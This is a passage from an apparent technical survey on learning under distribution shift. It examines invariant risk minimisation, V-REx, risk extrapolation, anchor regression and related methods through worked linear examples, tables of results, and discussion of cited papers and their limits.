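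The results on real data are mixed. Du and Xiang trained models on five western cities and used them to predict COVID case counts in eight cities and counties, most of them in the eastern United States. The new method had a lower error than least squares in five of the eight. In the four places with the fewest cases, its average error was 0.117, compared with 0.168 for least squares and 0.107 for a penalty that matches features given the label. Without New York County, however, least squares has a lower average error than the new method in this group. In the four places with the most cases, the average error was 0.506 for the new method, 0.554 for least squares and 0.624 for the penalty. A method that looks for features with a fixed relation to the label found none, which suggests that the relation changed, although nobody knows which equations changed.

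### The same idea for classes

Goddard and Xiang apply this idea to classes, as in the earlier example of 60-year-olds and their average temperature. If m₁ and m₀ are the average temperatures of sick and healthy patients at a given age, and m is the average of all patients of that age in the new hospital, then

P(sick | age) = (m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

The stable averages m₁ and m₀ come from labelled training data, while m needs only unlabelled data. Unlike Du and Xiang's method, this one doesn't require linear relations.

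With L classes there are L − 1 unknown probabilities, so the method needs L − 1 effects of the label with fixed equations. The averages of these effects must also differ enough between classes to determine the probabilities uniquely. The formula becomes unreliable where the classes have similar averages. If m₁ and m₀ differ by 2 °C, an error of 0.1 °C in m changes the estimated probability by 0.05, but if they differ by only 0.2 °C, the same error changes it by 0.5.

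The classifier uses the patient's age but not the patient's own temperature, because temperature is an effect of the label and the theorem excludes such effects as inputs. If a quarter of 60-year-olds are sick, it classifies every 60-year-old as healthy, including those with a fever. Du and Xiang's rule does use the individual's value of X2 when the noise variance is stable.

Goddard and Xiang choose the features by minimising an estimate of the test error plus a penalty. The estimate is one minus the classifier's average confidence on the test inputs, so a confident but wrong classifier can have a low estimated error. The penalty is meant to exclude such classifiers by comparing the average errors in predicting the label's effects across training environments. Goddard and Xiang also bound the test error, and the bound grows with any change in the averages assumed to be fixed and with the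 errors in estimating them.

In simulations with two classes and one stable effect, Goddard and Xiang's method classified about 95% of cases correctly, while an ordinary neural network reached about 45%. The simulation was hard for ordinary training because the coefficients of the label's causes were positive in training and zero or negative at test. Accuracy fell in simulations with up to six classes and only one stable effect, where Goddard and Xiang filled in the missing equations by assuming a logistic model for the class probabilities.

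They also predicted which of three brightness levels a green light had in a laboratory light tunnel. The neural-network version of the method had the highest accuracy for all three choices of test environment. However, the brightness was set at random, with no causes among the measurements, and its range differed between environments. The experiment therefore tests a change in class proportions more than a change in how causes produce the label.

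### Hidden variables that shift

A coefficient can also appear to change because a variable is missing. If salt intake determines how fast blood pressure rises with age, the equation with both age and salt may be the same in every town, even though the relation between blood pressure and age alone differs from town to town. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026) study a linear version of this problem in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, where a hidden variable H affects both the features and the label. The causal coefficients stay fixed while the distribution of H changes.

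Take a feature A that is unrelated to H, and a feature B that equals H plus noise of variance 1. Let

Y = A + q·B + H + noise

The best coefficient on A is always 1. The best coefficient on B is q + Var(H)/(Var(H) + 1), because B also measures H. If Var(H) is 1 in training and 4 at test, the best coefficient on B rises from q + 0.5 to q + 0.8. Weighting the training data to match the test inputs cannot correct this change.

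Dharmakeerthi and colleagues' remedy is to predict only from combinations of features, such as A, that H does not affect. They find these combinations with labelled training data and unlabelled test data, by minimising

training risk + υ·(size of the coefficients)² + (η/2)·(change in the variances and covariances of the combinations)²

The last term is a form of marginal matching. It is useful here because only H shifts, and H changes the features' variances as well as their relation to the label. It would miss the change in the first example of this section, where the distribution of age was the same in both towns.

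Nearly all local solutions provably avoid the directions affected by H when η is large. The bound on the remaining overlap, measured as the cosine of an angle, shrinks slowly, by a factor of ten when η rises by a factor of 1,000. A second result limits how far test risk can exceed training risk, but both risks can be high even when the gap between them is small.

Dropping B often makes the predictions worse. The table gives the test risks in the example, leaving out the noise in Y that no rule can predict.

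| | Keep B with its training coefficient | Drop B |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 1.25 | 4.00 |
| q = −0.8 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

With q = −0.8, B's own effect on Y cancels its value as a measurement of H at test, so the best test coefficient on B is zero. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues give the exact condition under which dropping such features helps. If H is a single variable that varies more at test than in training, their condition requires q to have the opposite sign to H's direct effect on Y. With the variances above, dropping B helps only if q is between −1.1 and −0.5. A moderate η, which keeps part of B, can work better than a very large one.

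### Choosing the features for each environment

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, let the decision to use a feature depend on the new environment. Their example also has a hidden cause H:

Y = X1 + H + NY,  X3 = H − X1 + N3

All the independent variables start with variance 1. X3 is a proxy (an indirect measurement) for H, not a cause of Y. Without any shifts in training, least squares gives the rule X1, with risk 2, when it uses only the observed cause, and 1.5·X1 + 0.5·X3, with risk 1.5, when it uses both features.

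Whether it is better to use the proxy depends on what shifts. If the mean of H moves by δ, the risk becomes 2 + δ² without the proxy and 1.5 + δ²/4 with it, so the proxy becomes more valuable. If N3 becomes noisier, only the rule that uses the proxy gets worse, and dropping the proxy is better once the variance of N3 exceeds 3. Extra noise in N3 also increases the variance of X3 and weakens its correlation with X1, and both changes can be detected without labels.

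The method uses such signs in four steps:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of features, using all the training data together.
2. Measure each predictor's risk in every training environment.
3. Learn a rule that selects a predictor from a summary of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled inputs and apply the selected predictor.

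At least some training environments must disrupt the proxy, or the method can't learn when to drop it.

Alternatively, every coefficient can depend on the summary. This is more flexible but needs more data and can extrapolate badly. In Zuo and Wang's simulations, the flexible predictor had the lower error in the basic setting, 1.81 compared with 2.11, but the higher error when eight irrelevant features were added, 3.02 compared with 2.15.

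Zuo and Wang also predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, treating each of 730 days as an environment. Selecting features gave an error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for least squares and 30.4 for the flexible predictor. Invariant causal prediction found no usable features and had an error of 47.4. On census data from the US states and Puerto Rico, the error in predicting log income was 0.614 for feature selection, 0.617 for least squares and 0.613 for the flexible predictor. These differences are small relative to the variation between groups of states. When they replaced the learned summary with a fixed one, the flexible predictor's average error rose to 1.18, mainly because its error was 24.1 in Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states.

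### Shifts that unlabelled inputs cannot distinguish

Zuo and Wang also prove a limit on their method. Suppose that extra Gaussian noise of variance 8 enters either the hidden cause H or the proxy X3. In both cases, the variance of X3 rises by 8 and its covariance with X1 stays the same. Because all the variables are Gaussian, the observed inputs have the same distribution in both cases, but the risks are very different.

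| Rule | Noise added to H | Noise added to X3 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 only | 10 | 2 |
| X1 and X3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Best possible | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Extra variation in H makes the proxy more useful because H also affects Y, while extra noise in X3 makes the proxy less useful. A rule that receives only unlabelled inputs must make the same choice in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. More unlabelled data or a better summary cannot help. The limit also applies to the flexible predictor, and in this example no rule can have a risk below 3.5 in both cases.

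Recovering a changed coefficient from an effect has the same limit. In the example with age and dose, suppose c = 2 and X2 = Y + N2 in one town, while c = −2 and X2 = −Y + N2 in another. Regressing dose on age gives a slope of 2 in both towns, and the inputs have the same distribution, but every prediction that is right in one town has the wrong sign in the other. Any prediction rule therefore has an average risk of at least 5 across the two towns, which is the risk of always predicting zero. Du and Xiang's method avoids this only by assuming that the effect's equation stays fixed.

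Zuo and Wang conclude that these cases require outside information, such as knowledge of which shifts can occur. A few labels would also help. In the table above, the rule based on X1 alone has an average squared error of 10 in one case and 2 in the other, so ten labelled examples would usually distinguish the two cases.

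## Environments that are too alike or do not overlap

Every invariance penalty compares training environments, so its success depends on how they differ. If they are nearly identical, the penalty on an unstable feature is too small to stop the model from using it. If they are so different that no input could have come from both, a flexible model can learn a separate rule for each one, and IRM has no shared inputs on which to compare those rules.

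### Small differences and sampling error

Take the linear example with all other parameters equal to 1, and let the variance of the effect's noise, v2, differ by D between two environments. The risks of a rule with weight b on the effect then differ by b²·D. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so the V-REx penalty is

b⁴D²/4

For the ERM rule, which has b = 0.5, this is 0.016 when D = 1 but only 0.00016 when D = 0.1.

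In practice the risks are estimated from samples, so they would differ by chance even if the environments were identical. With Gaussian errors and n examples per environment, sampling noise adds about R²/n to the penalty on average, where R is the rule's risk. With R = 1 and n = 1,000, that is 0.001, six times the true penalty on the ERM rule.

Chance also adds more to the causal rule's penalty than to the ERM rule's, because the causal rule has a risk of 1 and the ERM rule has a risk of about 0.5. The table gives the average penalties for D = 0.1, with the IRMv1 penalty summed over both environments.

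| Rule | V-REx, unlimited data | V-REx, 1,000 examples each | IRMv1, unlimited data | IRMv1, 1,000 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: X1 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.0080 |
| ERM: 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 0.00016 | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.0073 |

With 1,000 examples, both penalties are on average lower for the wrong rule. For V-REx this reverses at about 4,800 examples per environment, compared with about 50 when D = 1. The number of examples needed grows as 1/D², so it quadruples when the difference between the environments is halved.

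A larger penalty weight does not solve this problem, because it multiplies the chance differences too. With unlimited data and D = 0.1, the causal rule has a lower V-REx objective than the ERM rule once β exceeds 6,400. With 1,000 examples, the penalty at that β adds 6.4 on average to the causal rule's objective, while the rule's two risks add up to only 2.

Arjovsky and colleagues reduce the problem for IRMv1 by multiplying the gradients of two random batches instead of squaring the gradient of one. If the batches share no examples, their chance errors are independent and average out to zero. But individual estimates still vary widely. With two batches of 500 from one of the environments above, their standard deviation is about ten times the ERM rule's true penalty.

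### Environments that vary in the same direction

More environments help only if they differ in new ways. Suppose a label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and each of three measurements equals a multiple of the label plus noise of variance 1. The multiple is always 1 for the stable measurement. The multiples for the two unstable measurements are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second.

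Each unstable measurement fails IRM's test, but their sum passes because it averages 3 times the label in both environments, with the same noise. The sum's error rate is 1.7%, compared with 15.9% for the stable measurement, so IRM keeps it. Using both together lowers the error to about 1%. If the unstable measurements average −2 and −1 times the label at test, the combined rule's error rises to 93%.

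Adding any number of environments whose multiples add up to 3, such as 3 and 0 or 1.5 and 1.5, would change nothing, because the sum of the two unstable measurements would still average 3 times the label. A third environment with multiples 1 and 1 would help, because no weighted combination of the two measurements would have the same average in all three environments.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves a general version of this for linear representations and unlimited data. Let E be the number of training environments and k the number of unstable features. If E is at most k and the environments' vectors of multiples are linearly independent, some representation that uses unstable features satisfies IRM and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor. If E is greater than k and some mild conditions hold, every useful predictor that satisfies IRM uses none of the unstable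 features.

The proof for small E constructs the misleading combination. Let μₑ be the vector of multiples in environment e, σₑ² the noise variance of the unstable features there, and p a vector of weights with length 1. The combination with weights p has average p·μₑ times the label and variance σₑ², so the label's log-odds are 2·(p·μₑ)/σₑ² times its value. They are the same function everywhere if

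p·μₑ = c·σₑ² for every e

with a single constant c. This is a system of E linear equations in k unknowns, and it has a solution when the vectors are independent and E is at most k. Each further environment adds an equation, until only combinations without unstable features remain.

For large E, the theorem requires that no μₑ be a weighted sum of the others with weights adding to 1, which excludes the environment with multiples 3 and 0. It also requires a ratio computed from the variances to differ between at least two environments. The example violates this second condition because its variances are equal, but the direct argument above covers it.

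The same paper tests the threshold on simulated data with three stable and six unstable features. The stable features allow 71.9% accuracy, and the unstable ones allow almost perfect accuracy until their relation to the label reverses. With up to six environments, IRM behaved much like ERM and failed after the reversal, though at six it occasionally found the invariant solution. With seven or more, it did far better. Training was unstable and often ended at the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

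Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier given a condition of this kind for regression. Their environments are in "linear general position of degree r" if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and, for every non-zero vector x,

dim span { Eₑ[X·Xᵀ]·x − Eₑ[X·ε] } > d − r

Here d is the number of inputs, r is the rank of the representation (the number of independent features it keeps), and ε is the part of the label that the stable features do not predict. Each environment contributes one vector to the set in braces. The condition requires these vectors to span more than d − r dimensions for every x. If it holds, a linear predictor that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across every other environment the theorem allows.

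In the linear example with w1 = w2 = 1 and x = (1, 0), each environment's vector is (v1, v1 − vY). If only v2 changes, every environment has the same vector, so the condition fails even with a hundred environments. IRM still found the causal rule from two such environments, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues' simulations had 20 inputs and three environments, while the theorem would require more than 12 environments for a representation of rank 10. They acknowledge that the theorem is pessimistic and report that two environments are often enough in practice.

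For the nine features in the experiment above, the theorem would require more than nine environments instead of seven. It also does not determine the rank of the trained representation, so it gives no guarantee for the solution that IRM finds.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that environments drawn at random almost never violate the condition on directions, but real environments are not random draws. Two random halves of one data set have the same distribution, so treating them as separate environments adds no information. Shuffling removes existing differences, as when the makers of MNIST mixed the writers of the original digits across the training and test sets. Splitting the data by some other variable creates differences, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations or destroy the stable relation.

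### Experiments with similar environments

In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) varied how much the two training sets of Colored MNIST differed in how often colour matched the label. The average match rate was always 80%, so colour predicted the label better than shape did. When the sets do not differ, no method can identify which feature is unstable. IRMv1 did better than ERM as soon as there was any difference, and better than guessing once the difference reached 5 percentage points. As the difference grew further, its accuracy rose towards the 70.6% reached by a network trained on greyscale images.

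Each training set had 25,000 images. At that size, the chance difference between two proportions near 80% has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, compared with about 1.8 points for sets of 1,000 images, so a difference of 5 points is easy to distinguish from sampling noise. The gradual rise in accuracy at differences above 5 points therefore probably has another cause, such as the small size of the penalty relative to the risk.

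The stable feature is rarely perfectly stable, so Choe and colleagues also varied the label noise between environments, keeping its average at 25% and the difference in colour at 10 points. IRMv1 reached 66.2% at test with equal label noise and 70.4% when the noise differed by 5 points. Its accuracy was close to 50% when the noise differed by 10 points, and with larger differences it fell towards ERM's as the network came to rely on colour. For IRMv1 to work, the unstable relation therefore has to differ more between environments than the supposedly stable one.

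In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, two environments were enough for text classifiers with 768 inputs, each a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model. The experiments covered three data sets and three ways of creating a misleading association with the label. For two of the three ways, the association held in 70% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. When the association was reversed in the test data, IRM was between 6.9 and 58.1 points more accurate than ERM in all nine combinations. Two environments may have sufficed because each experiment contained only one deliberately unstable feature, while a collection of real documents could have many.

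### Does a larger shift also help ordinary training?

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that a large enough difference between training environments leads even ERM to the invariant rule. They start from a version of the linear example in which ERM's weight on the effect is vY/(vY + v2), which is small when v2 is large.

But that depends on the level of v2, not on how much v2 changes between environments. With vY = 1 and v2 equal to 100 and 101 in two almost identical environments, ERM's weight on the effect is 0.01. With v2 equal to 0.001 and 0.1, the environments are very different by Zheng and Teng's measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the weight is 0.95. Their regression experiment has the same problem, because going from three environments to thirty brought ERM closer to the causal rule but also raised the average v2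 from 2 to 15.5. A single environment with v2 = 15.5 would give the same weight of about 0.06.

They also offer a theorem about E environments with noise-free labels, in which the divergence between any two is at most α. For any learned function, it says, the share of environments in which the function is noticeably wrong is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

1 − (α + log 2)/log(E − 1) + √( log(1/δ)/(2E) )

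provided that E is at least 2·exp(α) + 1. The bound falls as α rises, from which they conclude that more shift helps.

The theorem cannot be right as stated. Because α is only an upper limit, thirty identical environments satisfy the assumption with α = 2.67, about the largest value allowed. For δ = 0.05 the bound is then 0.22, but a function that is wrong in all thirty has a share of 1. The first part of the expression has the form of Fano's inequality, which gives a lower limit on error, not an upper one. Zheng and Teng list the required number of environments among their limitations, and they do not enforce it in their experiments.

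Their tests on Colored MNIST compare two pairs of training sets. The table gives accuracy in percent when colour matches the label in 10% of test cases.

| | Colour matches in 90% and 80% of training cases | Colour matches in 90% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3 | 49.5 |
| IRM | 15.2 | 57.4 |
| V-REx | 28.0 | 49.4 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 64.5 | 64.5 |

The sets in the second pair differ more from each other, but colour is also a weaker predictor there. On average, colour matches the label in 70% of cases, compared with 85% in the first pair, which has the benchmark's usual proportions. Shape matches in 75%, so ERM would probably favour shape in the second pair whether or not the sets differed. Zheng and Teng also kept one set fixed and weakened colour step by step in the other, which again changed both the difference between the sets and colour's average match rate. Choe and colleagues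 avoided this by holding the average constant. IRM's 15.2% on the usual proportions is far below the 66% that others have reported, so its training here probably went wrong.

### Extrapolating the penalty

When more varied data are unavailable, researchers can try to imitate them. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) first shows why a small IRMv1 penalty is weak evidence of invariance. If a model's total training risk is at most δ, its squared gradient in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how fast the gradient can change. A network that fits the training data almost perfectly can therefore have a penalty near zero whatever features it uses.

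Their remedy is to weight the environments so that the penalty corresponds to a more extreme environment than any in the data:

1. For each example, compute the derivative of its loss with respect to the scale of the prediction, and square it.
2. Average these squares within each environment to get Jₑ. IRMv1 averages first and then squares. With the order reversed, the Jₑ of a mixture of environments is the average of their separate values.
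3. Combine the Jₑ using weights that add up to 1, where a weight may be negative but not below a chosen limit.
4. Penalise the largest total that such weights can produce.

If J is 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, and weights can go as low as −1, the largest weighted sum is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. A second version adds the sum of the values of J across environments to a multiple of their variance.

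Extrapolation can only extend differences that already exist between environments. In the linear example, weights of 11 and −10 on the risks of environments with v2 = 1.05 and 0.95 give the risk at v2 = 2.05. If w2 was the same in both environments, these weights don't show the effect of changing it. If the environments are identical, every choice of weights gives the same total. The weights also multiply the true difference and its sampling error by the same factor, so a difference too small to detect stays undetectable.

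A drawback of changing the order of averaging and squaring is that the causal rule's penalty is no longer zero. In the linear example with all parameters equal to 1, J is 4 for the causal rule, 3 for the ERM rule and 0 for always predicting zero. A very large penalty weight would therefore favour predicting zero.

Yoshida and Slavakis tested the method on simulated data with five causes and five effects of the label. One parameter set the standard deviation of both the causes and the noise in the effects. The coefficients should be 1 for the causes and 0 for the effects, and the table gives the mean squared error of the estimates.

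| Parameter in the two environments | IRMv1, causes | IRMv1, effects | Extrapolated, causes | Extrapolated, effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.487 | 0.205 | 0.218 | 0.131 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.418 | 0.686 | 1.006 | 0.564 |

Extrapolation reduced the error in every row, most in the middle one. In the last row, setting all ten coefficients to zero would have given an error of 1 on the causes and 0 on the effects, which is slightly better than extrapolation on the causes and much better on the effects. So extrapolation helped when the environments were moderately similar, but it did not produce useful estimates when they were very similar.

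On Colored MNIST with a large network, the variance-based version raised test accuracy from IRMv1's 64.7% to 68.1%. IRMv1's penalty was close to zero in the last 50 rounds of training, but both new versions had higher test accuracy despite their higher penalties. On PACS, which contains images in four styles, the variance-based version reached 75.9%, compared with 75.5% for IRMv1 and 76.7% for ERM.

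### Features that reveal the environment

The opposite problem arises when the inputs show which environment they came from. Suppose every image in the second training set of Colored MNIST has a white pixel in one corner, and no image in the first set does. A network can then learn to give the label suggested by colour a probability of 80% when the pixel is dark and 90% when it is white.

This rule satisfies exact IRM. The constraint compares the expected label only at feature values that occur in both environments, and once the representation includes the pixel, there are none. In general, let fₑ be the best predictor in environment e, and let T be a feature that identifies the environment. The single function

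g(x, T) = f_T(x)

is optimal in every environment at once, so it satisfies the constraint and also has the lowest possible training risk. IRM then gives the same answer as ERM would with a flexible enough model, and relies on colour just as ERM does.

The practical penalties fail too. Under IRMv1, the network can use the pixel to output log-odds of 1.39 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second, in favour of the class that the colour indicates. These are the correct log-odds in each environment, so both derivatives are zero. V-REx would penalise this network, because its classification loss is 0.50 in the first environment and 0.33 in the second. But the network can also use the pixel to lower its confidence in the second environment, so that it assigns the indicated class a probability of 64% instead of 90%. The loss is then 0.50 in both environments, below the 0.56 of the best rule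 based on shape, so this colour rule has the lower V-REx objective at any β.

The revealing feature does not have to appear in every image. Suppose 90% of the images in each set have a caption naming their source. The constraint still rules out colour for images without a caption, but a model can use colour on the captioned images and shape on the rest. If the test images have the same captions in the same proportions, and colour reverses as in the original benchmark, the error is 0.9·0.90 + 0.1·0.25, or about 84%.

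Different class proportions make such a feature even more attractive. In the example of the clinic and the ward, the log-odds of disease were 2x and 2x + 2.20, so exact IRM rejected the symptom score x. If T is 0 at the clinic and 1 on the ward, the rule

2x + 2.20·T

is correct in both, and IRM accepts it. The revealing feature supplies exactly the correction for prevalence that the constraint requires. Suppose T is the model of a machine, and a new hospital with a prevalence of 20% has the same machine as the ward. The rule then uses the ward's threshold and is wrong in 43.5% of cases.

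Guo, Zhang and colleagues describe this weakness in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021). They argue that IRM works on Colored MNIST because the two training sets are so similar that a network cannot easily lower the penalty by learning to recognise the environment. Colour agrees with the digit's shape in 65% of images in one set and 70% in the other, so guessing the set from shape and colour succeeds only 52.5% of the time.

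Guo and colleagues then built a harder version in which class 1 can make up 90% of one training set and 10% of the other. If each class keeps its mix of shapes, a model could identify the training set from shape alone in 70% of cases. As they gradually moved the training data from the original version towards the harder one, IRM's accuracy fell on both versions' test sets. The relation between colour and label also changed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of recognising the environment.

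### Larger differences and overlapping inputs

Environments can differ in how a feature relates to the label and in what the inputs look like. A larger difference in how the feature relates to the label makes an unstable feature easier to detect. For example, colour could match the label for 95% of the images in one training set and 55% in the other, while both sets still contained red and green digits of every shape. IRM could then compare the labels of similar images across the two sets and would find a large difference.

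The more the inputs differ between environments, the fewer similar images there are to compare. In the quadratic example, where the two ranges of X1 met only at 1, suppose the law were Y = X1² in the first environment and Y = 1.2·X1² in the second. A flexible function could follow the first law up to 1 and the second law beyond it, and it would satisfy exact IRM even though the law had changed. A straight line would fail exact IRM, but it also failed when the law was the same in both environments, so its failure would not show that the law had changed.

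PACS may be a practical example of environments that do not overlap, since photographs and sketches are easy to tell apart. A network that recognises the style of an image can satisfy IRM by using a separate rule for each style. This could explain why IRM does not clearly improve on ERM on PACS, though other explanations are possible.

One way to check for this problem is to train a second classifier to predict the environment from the representation. If its accuracy is near chance, the environments overlap and IRM can compare them. If it is almost always right, satisfying IRM's constraint is very little evidence of invariance.

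Removing the revealing feature, T, requires a different penalty, such as class-conditional matching, which excludes T because its distribution differs between environments even within a class. Balancing the classes removes the advantage T gets from unequal class prevalence, but T still helps the model use colour.

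## Test conditions beyond the training range

Even training environments that overlap and differ in useful ways may all be milder than the test environment. In the linear example, where Y = w1·X1 + NY and X2 = w2·Y + N2, a test environment can lie outside the training range in three ways. The noise in X2 can vary more than it did in training, the coefficient w2 can change after staying constant in training, or X1 can take values that never occurred in training. One can calculate from the training data how much extra noise in X2 increases prediction error, but not how much a new w2 does. For new X1 values, the calculation depends on what one assumes about the shape of the function.

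### A larger shift in a familiar direction

A common approach to robustness is to minimise the worst training risk, which also protects against every mixture of the training environments. On Colored MNIST this selects colour, because the colour rule's worst training error is 0.20 and the shape rule's is 0.25. Minimax risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* alongside V-REx, goes beyond mixtures:

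minimise over f: the largest value of Σₑ λₑ·Rₑ(f), where the weights λₑ add up to 1 and none is below λ_min

The largest value puts the weight λ_min on every environment except the one with the highest risk. With m environments, the objective is therefore

(1 − m·λ_min)·maxₑ Rₑ(f) + λ_min·Σₑ Rₑ(f)

At λ_min = 0, the objective is the worst training risk. A negative λ_min subtracts the risks of the easier environments, which continues the trend from easy to hard. On Colored MNIST, a weight of 8 on the harder training environment and −7 on the easier one gives 8·80% − 7·90% = 10% as the share of green digits that belong to class 1, the same share as in the test environment. The same weights give the colour rule a risk of 8·0.20 − 7·0.10 = 0.90, which is its test risk. With these error rates, the shape rule has a lower objective than the colour rule when λ_min is below −0.5.

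In 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues, minimax risk extrapolation reached 66.1% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, compared with 22.3% for minimising the worst training risk. They still recommend V-REx, which they found simpler, more stable and more effective.

Affine weights add up to 1 but may be negative. Because a model's risk is linear in the probabilities of the examples, an affine combination of risks is the risk under the same combination of distributions, which may not itself be a valid distribution. On Colored MNIST, weights of 10 and −9 would make green digits belong to class 1 in −10% of cases. With more environments, this can happen with less extreme weights. Krueger and colleagues give an example with two independent binary features. The first feature is 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and the second with probability 0.1 or 0.9. The four combinations are the training environments.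 If the minimum weight λ_min is −½, the weights can be 2.5 on one environment and −½ on each of the others, which can give the second feature a "probability" of 1.7.

Negative probabilities are not always harmful. In the linear example with v2 = 1 and v2 = 2, weights of −3 and 4 give a negative density near N2 = 0. But the combination has the same variances and covariances as a real environment with v2 = 5, and the squared error of a linear rule depends only on those. Krueger and colleagues leave open how negative probabilities affect other models and losses. They also point out that the extrapolated objective can be non-convex, and so harder to minimize, even if every training risk is convex.

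### Small leftovers

A penalty of finite weight leaves some dependence on the unstable feature, and a larger shift magnifies it. Let w1, w2, v1 and vY equal 1, and let v2 be 1 and 2 in training. The rule 0.9·X1 + 0.1·X2 has the risk

0.81 + 0.01·v2

so its training risks are 0.82 and 0.83. They differ by only 0.01, a gap that sampling error can easily hide. At v2 = 100, the weight of 0.1 on X2 contributes 1.0 to the risk, which rises to 1.81. The causal rule X1 has a risk of 1 everywhere, so it is the better rule once v2 exceeds 19.

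V-REx selects this rule at β = 3,000, and minimax risk extrapolation selects it at λ_min = −7. λ_min is smaller in magnitude because, with two environments, minimax extrapolation amounts to a penalty on the absolute difference between the risks, which shrinks with the square of the weight on X2, more slowly than the V-REx penalty. The minimax objective equals the risk at v2 = 2 − λ_min, so λ_min = −7 gives the best linear rule for v2 = 9. The best linear rule for v2 = 100 would require λ_min = −98.

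### Guarantees for shifts up to a stated size

Other methods start from the largest shift to prepare for. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, describe two of them in terms of a common linear model:

X = A + η,  Y = β·X + ξ

Here X is the vector of features, β contains the causal coefficients, and A is a shift whose distribution varies between environments. The noise terms η and ξ have the same joint distribution in every environment, but they can be dependent, which allows for hidden common causes and for features that are effects of Y. The reference training environment has no shift. The user bounds the average square of the test shift in every direction, and the method minimises the worst-case risk within that bound.

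Anchor regression sets the bound at γ times the average squared change in the features' means across the training environments. Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG) adds the variance of the shift, so it also covers environments in which a feature only becomes noisier. In the example with v2 = 1 and v2 = 2, the means are the same in both environments, so anchor regression's bound is zero. With equal amounts of data from each, DRIG's bound allows v2 to rise to 1 + γ/2, so γ = 198 covers every v2 up to 100.

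The resulting rule gives X2 a weight of 1/101. Its risk is 0.98 in the reference environment and 0.99 at v2 = 100, slightly below the causal rule's risk of 1 in both cases. The causal rule is better only if v2 can exceed 201. When the shift has a known limit, a rule can therefore give an unstable feature some weight, though very little if the limit is high.

Berarducci and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee with weaker assumptions. According to their comparison, anchor regression needs data on the variables that drive the shifts, and DRIG needs a linear causal model and a reference environment. Their own theorem requires only that the variances and covariances be finite. It covers every environment whose matrix of average squares and products is at most

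½·M₊ + (γ/2)·M_Δ

where M₊ is the sum of the two training environments' matrices and M_Δ is a version of their difference with its negative directions made positive. They prove that the worst risk in this class is exactly the average training risk plus γ/2 times a measure of how much the rule is exposed to the difference. In the example that measure is the squared weight on X2, so γ = 197 covers v2 up to 100 and leads to the same rule as DRIG.

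The guarantee covers only shifts in directions in which the training environments differ. If v1 was the same in both training environments, no value of γ covers a larger v1, although a larger v1 would not affect the causal rule. Choosing γ also requires a judgement about future environments, because the training data show the directions in which environments vary but not how far the next one will shift.

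### Directions in which nothing has varied

Anchor regression and DRIG can calculate a worst-case risk because the gap between training risks shows how much a rule's risk rises with each unit of shift. If a feature never shifted in training, there is no gap to measure, and causal models that fit the same data can imply different test risks.

Suppose X is the only feature. In every training environment, X has variance 1 and Y equals X plus independent noise of variance 1. X might cause Y, or a hidden variable H might cause both, with X = H and Y = H + noise. The training data are identical in the two cases. At test, a shift with a mean square of 9 is added to X. If X causes Y, then Y shifts too, but if H causes both, the shift only makes X a less accurate measurement of H.

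| Rule | Test risk if X causes Y | Test risk if H causes both |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5·X | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.1·X | 9.1 | 1.9 |

The rule X is best in the first case and 0.1·X in the second. If we don't know which case holds, the linear rule with the lowest worst-case risk is 0.5·X, with a risk of 3.5. Kostin and colleagues call the largest risk over all models compatible with the training data the worst-case robust risk. No algorithm can guarantee a risk below its minimum. The example has to assume that the true coefficient lies between 0 and 1, because if it could be any number, every rule's worst-case risk would be infinite.

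V-REx and IRM would select X here because the training environments are identical. Unlabelled test inputs could be used to estimate the size of the shift but not to determine which case holds, because X has the same test distribution in both cases. A single labelled environment in which X shifts would be enough to distinguish the two cases, because the best coefficient stays at 1 only if X is the cause.

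Kostin and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, existing robust methods are suboptimal when the training data only partly determine the worst-case risk. On gene-expression data, the method that accounted for this uncertainty generalised better than the existing methods, and its advantage grew as a larger share of the test data came from unseen environments. The theory excludes shifts that act directly on Y or on the hidden variables.

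Invariances can carry over to unseen environments if all environments belong to a sufficiently regular family. Kamath and colleagues consider families in which a parameter θ determines the whole distribution. They show that continuity in θ is not enough by constructing a family, with θ between 0 and 1, in which even data from every θ below ¼ are not enough to determine which representations are invariant, because the distribution can start to change in a different way after that point. A stronger condition is that every probability is an analytic function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it near each point. Such a function cannot stay constant over an interval and then start to change. If there are also finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two training environments are enough to identify all the representations that satisfy exact IRM across the family. For the scale-only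 condition behind IRMv1, the theorem requires a whole range of θ in training, and so infinitely many environments. Data from a few environments cannot confirm that the family is analytic.

### Stable features with new values

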